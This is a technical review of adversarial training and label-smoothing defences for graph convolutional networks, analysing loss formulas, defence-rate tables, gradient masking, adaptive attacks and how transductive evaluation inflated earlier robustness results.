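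It is not obvious why a second copy should be more robust than the first. The same 2015 paper states that, with perfect training on soft labels alone, the second network would give exactly the first one's probabilities on the training data. Any benefit has to come from imperfect training or from differences outside the training data. With only 267 labelled nodes on Cora, two GCNs could easily agree on those nodes and disagree on others.

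The temperature may also soften the labels less than expected. Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of an already trained model, which always evens out the probabilities. Chen and colleagues set the temperature before the first GCN trains, so the GCN can partly cancel the effect by learning larger scores. For example, scores of 60, 20 and 10 at a temperature of 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 6, 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1.

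### The weights in the combined loss

Chen and colleagues combine the soft-label loss $L_s$ and the hard-label loss $L$ as

$$L_{all} = \frac{1}{T^2+1}\, L_s + \frac{T^2}{T^2+1}\, L.$$

At a temperature of 10, the loss as printed gives the soft labels a weight of 1/101 and the hard labels a weight of 100/101, so it is about 99% ordinary cross-entropy.

Hinton and colleagues do the reverse. They multiply the soft term by $T^2$ and report that a considerably lower weight on the hard labels generally worked best. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the effect of the temperature on the gradient. If the first model's scores are $v_k$, with probabilities $p_k$ at temperature $T$, the gradient of the soft term with respect to the second model's score $z_k$ is

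$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{T}(q_k - p_k) \approx \frac{1}{K T^2}(z_k - v_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The approximation holds at high temperatures when each model's scores average zero. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the scores by $T$, and the other from the fact that a high temperature brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. The weighting by $T^2$ is still the convention, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

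The effect is easy to see for a single node. Suppose that the first GCN gives it scores of 6, 2 and 1, the second GCN currently gives it 4, 3 and 2, and the first class is right. Both kinds of label push the second GCN to raise the first score. The size of the push is the gradient with respect to that score, here with the hard-label term at a temperature of 1, as in Hinton and colleagues:

| Weights at $T=10$ | Push from soft labels | Push from hard labels |
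|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0072 | 0.335 |
| As printed: 1/101 soft, 100/101 hard | 0.00007 | 0.331 |
| Exchanged: 100/101 soft, 1/101 hard | 0.0071 | 0.0033 |

With the printed weights, the hard labels influence training more than 4,000 times as strongly as the soft ones, so the second GCN is almost an ordinary GCN. Swapping the weights would make the soft labels about twice as influential as the hard ones, which is what distillation normally aims for. The printed formula therefore quite likely contains a mistake.

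Chen and colleagues report in the preprint that smoothing distillation lowered accuracy on clean graphs for Cora and Citeseer, and they attribute the drop to the knowledge transferred by distillation. A distillation term with a weight of 1% should have had little effect, so the drop also suggests that the actual weight was higher. But they may also have computed the hard-label term at a temperature of 10, which could affect accuracy by itself, so the weights they used in the experiments remain uncertain.

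### The smoothing cross-entropy loss

The other kind of smoothing needs no first model. It replaces the usual target, 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, with 1 for the right class and $1/K$ for each other class:

$$L_{smooth} = -\sum_{l} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{Y}_{lk} \ln Y'_{lk}, \qquad \hat{Y}_{lk} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the right class of node } l,\\ 1/K & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

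where $Y'_{lk}$ is the model's probability that node $l$ belongs to class $k$.

These targets do not add up to 1. For Cora's seven classes, they add up to $1 + 6/7 = 13/7$, so no set of probabilities can match them. To find the probabilities that minimise the loss for one node, write $t_k$ for the targets and $p_k$ for the probabilities. Moving a little probability from one class to another lowers $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$ unless the ratio $t_k/p_k$ is the same for every class. At the minimum, each probability is therefore its target divided by the sum of the targets:

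$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{13/7} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{1/7}{13/7} = \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.08.$$

The ideal model under this loss therefore assigns a probability of only 54% to the true label, even on training nodes. Chen and colleagues say that the loss encourages high confidence in the true label and an even spread over the false ones, but it produces only the even spread.

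Ordinary label smoothing, which they name as their inspiration, is much milder. It comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper on image classification, and takes a share $\epsilon$ of the target away from the right class and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

$$q'_k = (1-\epsilon)\, q_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K},$$

where $q_k$ is the hard label. These targets always add up to 1. With seven classes and a common choice of $\epsilon = 0.1$, they are 0.914 for the right class and 0.014 for each other class.

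Multiplying ordinary smoothed targets with $\epsilon = 7/13$ by $13/7$ gives exactly the targets of the smoothing cross-entropy loss. On Cora, the new loss is therefore ordinary label smoothing with more than five times the usual $\epsilon$, and with the whole loss scaled up by 1.86. The general formula is $\epsilon = K/(2K-1)$, so the strength depends on the number of classes:

| Network | Classes | Best probability, right class | Best probability, each other class | Equivalent $\epsilon$ |
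|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol.Blogs | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Cora | 7 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The right class still has the highest probability in every case, so a model can reach the minimum without making any errors. Smoothing changes when training stops raising the right class's score. For targets that add up to 1, the gradient with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the target, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) sets out. With hard labels and a probability of 0.9, the gradient is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so training keeps raising the score. At the same probability, the smoothing cross-entropy loss on Cora gives a gradient of $\tfrac{13}{7}(0.9) - 1 = +0.67$, so training lowers the score.

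With hard labels, the loss has no minimum at any finite score. The smoothing cross-entropy loss is lowest when the right class leads each of the others by $\ln K$, which is 1.95 on Cora and 0.69 on Pol.Blogs. The two-class case shows where this limit comes from. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) splits ordinary label smoothing into cross-entropy and a penalty on large scores. Splitting the loss for Pol.Blogs in the same way gives

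$$L_{smooth} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(2 + 2\cosh m\right),$$

where $m$ is the right class's lead. The first term is half the usual cross-entropy and falls as $m$ grows. The second is smallest when the two scores are equal and rises as they move apart in either direction.

The two kinds of smoothing are closely related. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing is the same as distillation from a first model that gives every class an equal probability on every input. In these terms, the smoothing cross-entropy loss on Cora gives 54% of the weight to that uniform model, while smoothing distillation, with the printed weights, gives 1% to a first model trained on the task.

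### Combining the parts

Chen and colleagues say that Ensemble combines global adversarial training, smoothing distillation and the smoothing cross-entropy loss, but give no formula for it. The simplest reading is that the second GCN trains on the altered graph, with $L_{smooth}$ replacing the hard-label term in the distillation loss. It is unclear whether the first GCN computes its soft labels on the clean graph or the altered one. This matters because the attack's flips are meant to mislead a GCN trained on the clean graph. Such a GCN may give the wrong class the highest probability on the altered graph, and its soft labels would then pass the error to the second GCN.

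Adversarial training with softened labels is also common for images. In the version described in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), both models receive the altered image, and the loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and a measure of how much their outputs differ. According to the paper, softened labels improve robustness and reduce robust overfitting, in which long training makes a model less robust on new images, but there is no unified explanation for these benefits.

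### Why smaller gradients might help

Chen and colleagues explain the defence in terms of the gradients that attackers use. When an output has a steep gradient with respect to an edge, a small change to that edge has a large effect, and harmful flips are easy to find. If smoothing makes the output flatter, the gradients shrink and give the attacker less to follow. Chen and colleagues say they aim for gradient masking, which makes gradients uninformative to an attacker but does not by itself make predictions harder to change.

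The same argument, in places almost word for word, appears in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which the preprint does not cite. That paper shows that if the scores stay the same, raising the temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to the input. In its experiments, distillation at high temperatures shrank the gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. But the temperature returns to 1 after training, and the paper gives an intuition, not a proof, for why the lower sensitivity should remain.

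The argument is weaker for graphs than it sounds. FGA picks the node pair with the largest gradient, so only the order of the gradients matters. In the four-node example, the three largest gradients were 4.00, 3.50 and 2.56. If all the gradients were divided by 100, FGA would still choose the same edge. It would also still add the whole edge, since the size of a flip does not depend on the gradient.

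Smaller gradients also do not necessarily mean that the model is more robust. Halving every entry of a GCN's last weight matrix, $W^{(1)}$, halves all its scores, and therefore halves both each node's margin and the effect of every flip on that margin. The model's predictions stay the same on every possible graph, so the same flips mislead it.

Softer labels can make the attacker's gradient larger. In a two-class model, the gradient of a node's loss is $1-p$ times the slope of its margin, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. Compare a model that is 98% sure of a node in Pol.Blogs with one at the smoothed optimum of 67%, and suppose they differ only in the scale of their scores. The margin falls from 3.89 to 0.69, and its slope falls in the same proportion, to about 18% of what it was. But $1-p$ rises nearly 17-fold, from 0.02 to 0.33, so the gradient ends up about three times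 as large.

In practice, training does more than rescale the scores. If softened labels lead a GCN to draw on more features, so that each neighbour has less influence on a prediction, an attacker will need more flips to change it. Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument does not show that this happens, so the evidence for smoothing has to come from experiments.

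## What the smoothing experiments found and what they left untested

Chen and colleagues tested their defences on Pol.Blogs, Cora and Citeseer, which have between 1,490 and 3,312 nodes. They trained on 8% to 10% of the nodes, used the same share for validation, and attacked nodes from the remainder one at a time, allowing one edge flip per target. FGA could only add or remove the target's own links. Against an undefended GCN, FGA succeeded for 66.27% of targets on average over the three networks, and Nettack for 49.18%. A third attack, by Dai and colleagues, succeeded for only 9.17%, so Chen's team left it out of the defence tests.

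These success rates are high for a single flip. Ngo and colleagues, who used a more balanced selection of targets, measured less than 30% for both attacks on Cora. The preprint's targets may have been easier to attack.

### The defence rates

The main measure is the average defence rate, which is the share of an attack's success that the defence removes. If the attack succeeds for a share $S_0$ of targets without the defence and $S_1$ with it, the rate is

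$$\frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}.$$

A rate of 25% brings 66% success down to about 50%, so one changed link would still mislead the model about half of the targets. A negative rate means that the defence helped the attacker. These are the rates in percent:

| Network | Attack | Smoothing cross-entropy | Smoothing distillation | Global training | Target-label training | Random edge dropping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
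| Pol.Blogs | FGA | 25.38 | 20.71 | 24.89 | 62.41 | 0.00 | 23.15 |
| Pol.Blogs | Nettack | 28.93 | 17.36 | 24.15 | 22.39 | 1.45 | 28.99 |
| Cora | FGA | 31.07 | 12.37 | 28.59 | 76.26 | −0.52 | 34.43 |
| Cora | Nettack | 20.51 | 18.62 | 21.84 | 12.87 | 3.47 | 22.05 |
| Cora | Average | 25.79 | 15.50 | 25.21 | 44.57 | 1.48 | 28.24 |
| Citeseer | FGA | 31.68 | 6.84 | 31.22 | 72.31 | −2.90 | 25.49 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 5.72 | 4.29 | 5.27 | 4.45 | 1.96 | 6.36 |

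Random edge dropping, the older method of Dai and colleagues (2018), has almost no effect. Target-label training has by far the highest rates under FGA, although Chen and colleagues concede that the comparison is not quite fair because this method protects only one class. No method helps much on Citeseer under Nettack, where every rate is between about 2% and 6%. Even the highest would lower Nettack's success only from 49% to 46%.

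Chen and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that target-label training and Ensemble outperform the other defences in all cases. Under Nettack, target-label training does worse than global training on all three networks. With target-label training excluded, Ensemble comes first in four of the six combinations of network and attack, but in three of those it leads by less than one percentage point. The preprint gives a single figure for each combination, without error bars, so leads that small are little evidence that Ensemble is better.

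Averaged over the six combinations, the smoothing cross-entropy loss alone reaches 23.9%, compared with 23.4% for Ensemble and 22.7% for global training. Softening the labels without altering the graph therefore works about as well as Ensemble. If the three parts of Ensemble stopped attacks independently, their separate rates on Cora would combine to about 53%, but Ensemble reaches only 28%. Either the parts protect mostly the same nodes or they interfere with each other.

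### Clean accuracy and confidence

Chen and colleagues show accuracy on unattacked graphs only in a chart. They say most of the defended models are about as accurate as the undefended GCN, but that smoothing distillation and target-label training do poorly on Cora and Citeseer. They don't give figures for how much accuracy these two methods lose.

This omission matters because losing clean accuracy can raise the defence rate. The rate covers only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. The following example assumes that each model's rate covers its own correctly classified nodes, which is the natural reading of the definition. Suppose that an undefended GCN gets 80 of 100 test nodes right and the attack flips 53 of them, a success rate of 66%. A second model gets only 70 right because it misclassifies ten of the nodes that the attack flipped in the first. The attack flips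 43 of those 70, a success rate of 61%, so the defence rate is 7% even though both models classify the same 27 nodes correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy, the share of all test nodes still classified correctly under attack, would avoid this problem, but the preprint does not report it.

The preprint's second measure, the average confidence difference, is how much an attack changes the gap between the highest wrong-class probability and the right-class probability. This measure favours softened labels by construction. Under the smoothing cross-entropy loss on Cora, the ideal model gives the right class a probability of 0.54 and every other class 0.08, a lead of 0.46. With hard labels the lead can approach 1, so an attack has about twice as much lead to remove. Either the formula or the figures also seem to be wrong, because an attack that reduces the right class's lead should produce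 a positive number, but all twelve values for Pol.Blogs are negative.

### Signs of gradient masking

Chen and colleagues write that their smoothing "benefits gradient masking", and they count this as an advantage. But a model is robust only if no allowed flip changes its prediction, however the attacker finds it. Even if masking leads FGA to pick a harmless edge, flipping the harmful one would still change the prediction. An attacker can look for that edge with gradients from an undefended model, with a different loss, or by trying the possible flips one by one.

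Masking should therefore show up as a defence that works well against one attack and badly against another with the same budget. Target-label training fits this description. On Cora, its rates imply that FGA's success falls from 66% to about 16%, but Nettack's only from 49% to about 43%. (These conversions are rough, since the preprint gives the undefended success rates only as averages over the three networks.) FGA was the stronger attack without the defence, but Nettack succeeds almost three times as often with it, so there must be many harmful flips that FGA no longer finds. FGA may also have supplied the flips for training, and the model may have learned to resist that particular kind of edge. Either way, the 76% rate is weak evidence of how well the defence works against other attacks.

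A further experiment in the preprint makes the problem clearer. It tests community detection on two tiny networks, PolBook (105 books about US politics) and Dolphins (62 dolphins). Chen and colleagues chose the flips by attacking a GCN, with or without a defence, and then ran other algorithms on the altered graph to see whether they still put the target node in the right community. One of these, Louvain, looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. On PolBook under FGA, Ensemble had a defence rate of 71.92% for Louvain.

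But Louvain has no defence in this experiment. The same algorithm runs in both cases, and the only difference is that the attacker used a defended GCN to choose the flips, and so chose worse ones. Anyone who trained an ordinary GCN on the same network would get the original flips back, and they would mislead Louvain just as often as before. The defence rate here measures only how badly a defended GCN serves as a guide for the attacker. (Five of the six rates for Louvain under Nettack are also identical, to two decimals, on PolBook and Dolphins, so at least one of the rows is probably a copying error.)

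For node classification, the preprint does not specify whether the attacks used the defended or the undefended GCN. Masking could explain part of the result if they used the defended one, while if they used the undefended one, the attacker never accounted for the defence.

### What happened with images

Researchers working on images had already seen this happen with defensive distillation. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) recount in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that an attack by Carlini and Wagner broke that defence.

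Distillation can hide the gradient an attacker needs. Suppose a model trained at a temperature of 10 gives the right class a score 120 points above every other class. Training divides the scores by 10, so this counts as a lead of 12. When the temperature returns to 1, each wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-120}$, or $10^{-52}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero and the attacker can't use it. The lead itself still has a usable gradient. An attacker can use the lead directly, as the Carlini–Wagner loss does, or divide the scores by 10 again before computing the loss. Smoothing distillation makes the same temperature change after training. The scores of a small GCN may never grow that large, but a careful test would use the lead anyway.

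Label smoothing has a similar history. Goibert and Dohmatob made the case for it in 2019 by testing four ways of softening labels on several image datasets. The resulting models withstood attacks better than normally trained ones, with almost no extra computation, while adversarial training took at least three times as long, and sometimes 15 times. The gains were uneven, though. For one small network on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under a one-step gradient attack was 16%, when guessing would give 10%. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for too few iterations in two of the set-ups, and that more "would have broken the models".

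Their theoretical argument has the same gap as Chen and colleagues' argument. They conclude that label smoothing helps by making the gradients smaller, but they treat the correct class's lead as fixed in their condition for a successful attack. They also prove that label smoothing penalises this lead, and smaller gradients don't help if the lead shrinks in proportion.

In 2020 came a much harsher test. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large CIFAR-10 network with heavily smoothed labels and compared it with a network that had gone through the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

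| Attack | Smoothed labels | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| One gradient step | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.13 |
| PGD images made on a normally trained network | 8.15 | 85.15 |

Under the standard 20-step attack, the smoothed network looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one. With better starting points, the same kind of attack reduces the smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero, while the adversarially trained network loses only about two points.

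Two other rows also show the masking. Twenty small steps do less damage to the smoothed network than one large step, although an attack with more steps should find more harmful images. Images made on a different network, without access to the smoothed one, mislead it far more often than images made to attack it directly. Harmful images therefore existed, but the smoothed network's own gradients led away from them. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness, but admit that they cannot fully explain why it changes the network in this way.

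They found a marked effect on ordinary PGD once the smoothing strength exceeded 0.3. The smoothing cross-entropy loss of Chen and colleagues is equivalent to a strength of 0.54 on Cora and 0.67 on Pol.Blogs, both well above that threshold. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a two-layer GCN is a much simpler function than a deep image network, and an attack that makes a single flip has no step size or starting point to choose badly.

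Softened labels can still help when added to real adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers an explanation based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a model tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", which an attacker can exploit. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models first learned to use such features and later dropped them to lower the training loss further. Accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% at its best to 42.5% at the end of training, while the paper's index of shared-feature use fell from 25.6 to 9.0. Softened labels leave some probability on the other classes, so the model has less reason to drop the shared features.

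The paper also proves a version of this for a simplified linear model with three classes. Above a certain attack strength, training with hard labels gives the shared features zero weight, and label smoothing raises that threshold. But in both the experiments and the proof, the model trains against a new worst-case perturbation at every step. Chen and colleagues train on one fixed graph, or with softened labels alone, so this evidence does not apply to their method.

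### Adaptive attacks on other graph defences

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that hardly anyone working on GNNs had used one. They sorted 49 published defences by type, picked seven popular ones, and then compared two kinds of attack on each. In the usual kind, the attacker chooses flips on an ordinary GCN and applies them to the defended model. In the adaptive kind, the attacker knows the defended model's weights and how the defence works.

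Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, which avoids depending on one arbitrary budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph, since a defender whose accuracy falls below that level would do better to ignore the graph too. Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN whose settings they had tuned with the same care.

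The worst case was SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. Nettack's flips mostly fall outside those patterns, so the simplification removes them and the defence looks excellent. The adaptive attack weights each possible flip by how much of it would survive the simplification, so it favours flips that get through, many of them links to nodes of high degree. On the citation network Cora ML, the attack brought accuracy below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges. Its first working version took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the attack on another defence, which deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features.

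Smoothing adversarial training appears in their list of 49 defences, but they tested none of the methods in its category. They give three reasons for leaving out adversarial training:

- It assumes a clean graph to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, training on variations of it might reinforce the damage.
- An adaptive poisoning attack would have to work backwards through every attack made during training, which is very expensive.
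- Adversarial training against edge changes was still an unsolved problem, because the reported gains seemed to come from other tricks, such as self-training.

The first two reasons concern poisoning. Smoothing adversarial training is unusually easy to test against evasion attacks, because the finished model is an ordinary GCN. The attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used on their undefended GCN would run on this model unchanged.

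### Tests missing from the preprint

With a budget of one flip, the worst case can be found without gradients by trying every flip. A node in Cora has 2,707 possible flips among its own links, one for each other node. Trying all of them for all 2,174 test nodes takes about 5.9 million predictions, or less than two hours at a millisecond each. Gradient masking can't stop this search, because it uses only the model's predictions. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a similar search, which tries every flip at the target or one of its neighbours and repeats this until the budget runs out. This was generally their most effective local attack.

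Larger budgets could change the results considerably. In the averaging example from the beginning, training weakened the misleading node's score from $-4$ to $-2$, so that one added link no longer changed the prediction. Two such links bring the average to

$$\frac{1+1+1-2-2}{5} = -0.2,$$

and the attack succeeds again. With a budget of one flip, the defence rate for this node would be 100%, and with two flips it would be 0%. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed local attacks to change up to twice as many links as the target has, which on Cora would be about eight for an average node. Chen and colleagues allowed one throughout, including on Pol.Blogs, where an average node has more than 25 links. They also tested no global attack, so there is no evidence about an attacker who has one budget for many nodes, the case for which Xu and colleagues trained.

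The experiments also included no graph larger than Citeseer. Running a separate attack for every labelled node is feasible with 330 such nodes, but the preprint gives no running times, so it is hard to judge how the method would scale to many thousands.

Every node-classification experiment was transductive, so the models may have done well under attack partly by memorising the clean graph. Only an inductive test, on nodes absent from the graph during training, would rule this out.

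## Why knowing the test nodes in advance inflated early results

In the transductive setting, the clean test nodes are already in the training graph. Gosch and colleagues showed that a defender can use this to get a perfect score against evasion attacks without learning anything that would help with a new node.

### A defence that stores the graph

Let nodes 1 to $m$ be the labelled ones and nodes $m+1$ to $n$ the test nodes. For a model $f$, the number of test errors on the clean graph $G$ is

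$$C(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f(G)_i, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Under the worst evasion attack within the budget, it is

$$R(f) = \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big).$$

Now take any trained GNN and give it a memory. The defender saves a copy of $G$ during training. At test time, the program discards whatever graph arrives, loads the saved copy and runs $f$ on that. Call this version $\tilde{f}$. Its output is always $f(G)$, so the attacker's flips have no effect, and

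$$C(f) = C(\tilde{f}) = R(\tilde{f}).$$

Proposition 1 of Gosch and colleagues is that every GNN has a perfectly robust version with the same clean accuracy, for any budget and any attack. With the memory added, the undefended GCN of Xu and colleagues would misclassify 18.2% of Cora's test nodes with or without an attack. Their adversarially trained GCN misclassified 22.0% under attack, so by this measure adding the memory is a better defence than adversarial training.

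Proposition 2 states that the memory also solves the min-max problem when the loss counts test errors. An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so $R(f) \ge C(f)$ for every model, and the lowest possible $R$ cannot be below the lowest possible $C$. If $f^*$ is the model with the fewest clean errors, its memory version reaches this limit, because $R(\tilde{f}^*) = C(f^*)$. The defender therefore minimises the worst-case error without running any attacks.

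Proposition 2 assumes that ordinary training finds the model with the fewest test errors, which no defender can guarantee because the test labels are hidden. Proposition 1 does not make this assumption and is enough to support the criticism. If a saved file can earn a perfect score, a high score is not evidence that a model has learned to resist misleading edges.

### Why the memory fails on new nodes

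In the inductive setting, a graph $G'$ arrives after training with a set $\mathcal{I}$ of new nodes, and only the errors on these nodes count:

$$R_{\text{ind}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G', y')} \left[\max_{\tilde{G}' \in \mathcal{B}(G')} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \ell_{0/1}\big(f(\tilde{G}')_i, y'_i\big)\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the graphs that might arrive, and the defender must choose a model before knowing which one will.

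Suppose a new paper joins Cora with four citations, one of which an attacker has added. The saved copy has no record of this paper, so the defender cannot use it to identify the three genuine links. The defender could ignore all four links, which would make the prediction immune to edge flips. But the prediction would then rest on the paper's words alone, which are a much weaker guide than words and links together. Perfect robustness is still possible in the inductive setting, but it now reduces accuracy.

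Gosch and colleagues also allow for graphs that change without growing, and for a separate graph at test time. If old nodes gain and lose links over time, restoring the saved copy undoes the genuine changes along with the malicious ones. The copy is useless if the test graph is a different one.

### Where the gain on Cora came from

The early defences did not store a copy of the graph, and an ordinary GCN cannot swap one in. The propositions therefore show only that a model can pass the test trivially. To find out whether earlier defences had benefited, Gosch and colleagues looked for a way for information about the clean test nodes to enter an ordinary model, and found that self-training provides one.

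Self-training starts with a first model, $f_{\theta'}$, which trains normally on the clean graph and then predicts a label for every unlabelled node. A second model starts from random weights and trains on all nodes, using the true labels where they exist and these predictions (pseudo-labels) everywhere else. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \right\}.$$

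The second sum compares the model's predictions on the attacked graph with targets that another model predicted from the clean graph. With the usual 140 labels on Cora, this sum covers the other 2,568 nodes, including every test node. The model is therefore trained on the test nodes themselves, and can memorise the predictions made for them from the clean graph, even though it doesn't store the graph itself.

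Xu and colleagues do not present self-training as part of their defence, but Gosch and colleagues say that the defence used it. The training loss is a sum over all nodes, and only 140 nodes have known labels during training, so the other labels must come from another source. Xu and colleagues mention predicted labels for the test nodes, from a separately trained model, when they describe how they evaluate their attacks.

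To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. Adversarial training used the PGD attack with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly more, and adversarial training without self-training could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. They found the same pattern with a budget of 5%, with other GNN designs and on Citeseer.

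Adversarial training alone can do harm, possibly because the loss then covers only the labelled nodes, so the attack concentrates its flips around them. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges, or 271 flips, comes to about two flips for each of the 140 labelled nodes, when an average node has only four links. The model would then learn from badly distorted neighbourhoods that look little like those of the test nodes. With pseudo-labels, the attack can target 2,708 nodes, and the same budget comes to one flip for every ten of them.

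One pattern in the original results is harder to explain by self-training. Xu and colleagues trained several GCNs on Cora, each with a different budget, and attacked each of them with a range of budgets. The table gives the share of test nodes misclassified, in percent:

| Attack budget | Normal training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
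| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Each model does best against the budget it was trained for. The model trained at 5% beats normal training by 5.9 points against a 5% attack, but by only 0.6 points against a 10% attack. Pseudo-labels don't depend on the attacker's budget, so if they were the whole explanation, this model should have kept more of its advantage. The two sets of results may differ because of changes in setup such as model size, since the later experiments used a GCN with 64 hidden features instead of 32. Either way, a defence is of little use if it loses nearly all its advantage when the attacker doubles the budget.

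### A perfect score from ignoring the edges

The GCNs in these experiments were still far from perfectly robust. Gosch and colleagues came much closer with GPRGNN, a more flexible model that computes scores for each node from its features alone, then learns how much weight to give the scores of nodes at each distance, up to ten links away. Training can set these weights so that the edges hardly matter, which is not possible with a GCN.

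They trained GPRGNN with pseudo-labels and a PGD attack whose budget was 100% of the edges, and then tested it with budgets up to the same size. These are its accuracies in percent on three citation networks, with no attack and with the largest budget:

| Attack | Cora | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.8 | 71.8 |
| PGD | 81.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| PR-BCD, which searches a random sample of node pairs at a time | 81.4 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
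| Greedy version of PR-BCD | 80.7 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| Greedy gradient attack, one flip at a time | 80.6 | 80.9 | 71.0 |

Accuracy falls by at most 1.4 percentage points, even when the attacker may make as many flips as the graph has edges. PGD with a tenth of that budget lowered the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML by 16.5 points. A GCN given the same adversarial training as GPRGNN also lost accuracy quickly as the budget grew.

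A model that makes so little use of the edges should not reach 82% on Cora, given that an ordinary network trained on 140 labels reached only 55.9%. But GPRGNN was trained with a pseudo-label for every test node. Gosch and colleagues conclude that it behaved like an ordinary network and memorised pairs of features and pseudo-labels. This is easy on Cora, where 1,433 word features identify most papers almost uniquely. The 82% is then roughly the accuracy of the first model's predictions on the clean graph, which GPRGNN memorised and could not reproduce this way for a paper it had never seen.

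The GCN's inflexibility had partly hidden the problem. Because the model had to use the graph's edges, earlier studies reported moderate gains that looked like real progress, instead of a perfect score that would have raised suspicion sooner.

### How many studies used this setting

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, four of which this report has not yet mentioned: *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* by Deng, Dong and colleagues (2019), *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* by Jin and Zhang (2019), *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training for Graph Neural Networks* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), and *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* by Guo, Li and colleagues (2022).

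| Study | Setting | Timing of the attack | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (2019) | Transductive | Evasion | Features |
| Feng and colleagues (2019) | Transductive | Evasion | Features |
| Jin and Zhang (2019) | Transductive | Evasion | Edges and features |
| Xu and colleagues (2019) | Transductive | Evasion | Edges |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) | Transductive | Evasion | Edges |
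| Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) | Transductive | Evasion | Edges |
| Li and colleagues (2022) | Transductive | Evasion | Edges and features |
| Guo and colleagues (2022) | Transductive | Evasion and poisoning | Edges |

All eight studies are transductive and include evasion attacks, to which the memorisation argument applies. They did not necessarily all inflate their results to the same degree. Gosch and colleagues traced the leak through pseudo-labels in the method of Xu and colleagues, and a study that does not use pseudo-labels would need a separate check.

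Later papers accept the criticism but don't always act on it. *EvA* (2025), which introduces an evolutionary attack on graphs, argues that the transductive setting gives false confidence and reports results for it only as a supplement. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) studies models that give each node a set of possible labels and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. It agrees that the setting is flawed and that many published defences exploit the flaw, but its own tests on graphs are still transductive. The guarantee depends on a group of calibration nodes, and in an inductive test the attacked nodes would influence these nodes too.

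### What this means for smoothing adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also attacked nodes from the training graph. A GCN with a saved copy of that graph would have had a 100% defence rate in every row of their results, even under Nettack on Citeseer, where none of their methods helped much. So their rates do not show how well the defence would protect a paper added to the graph after training.

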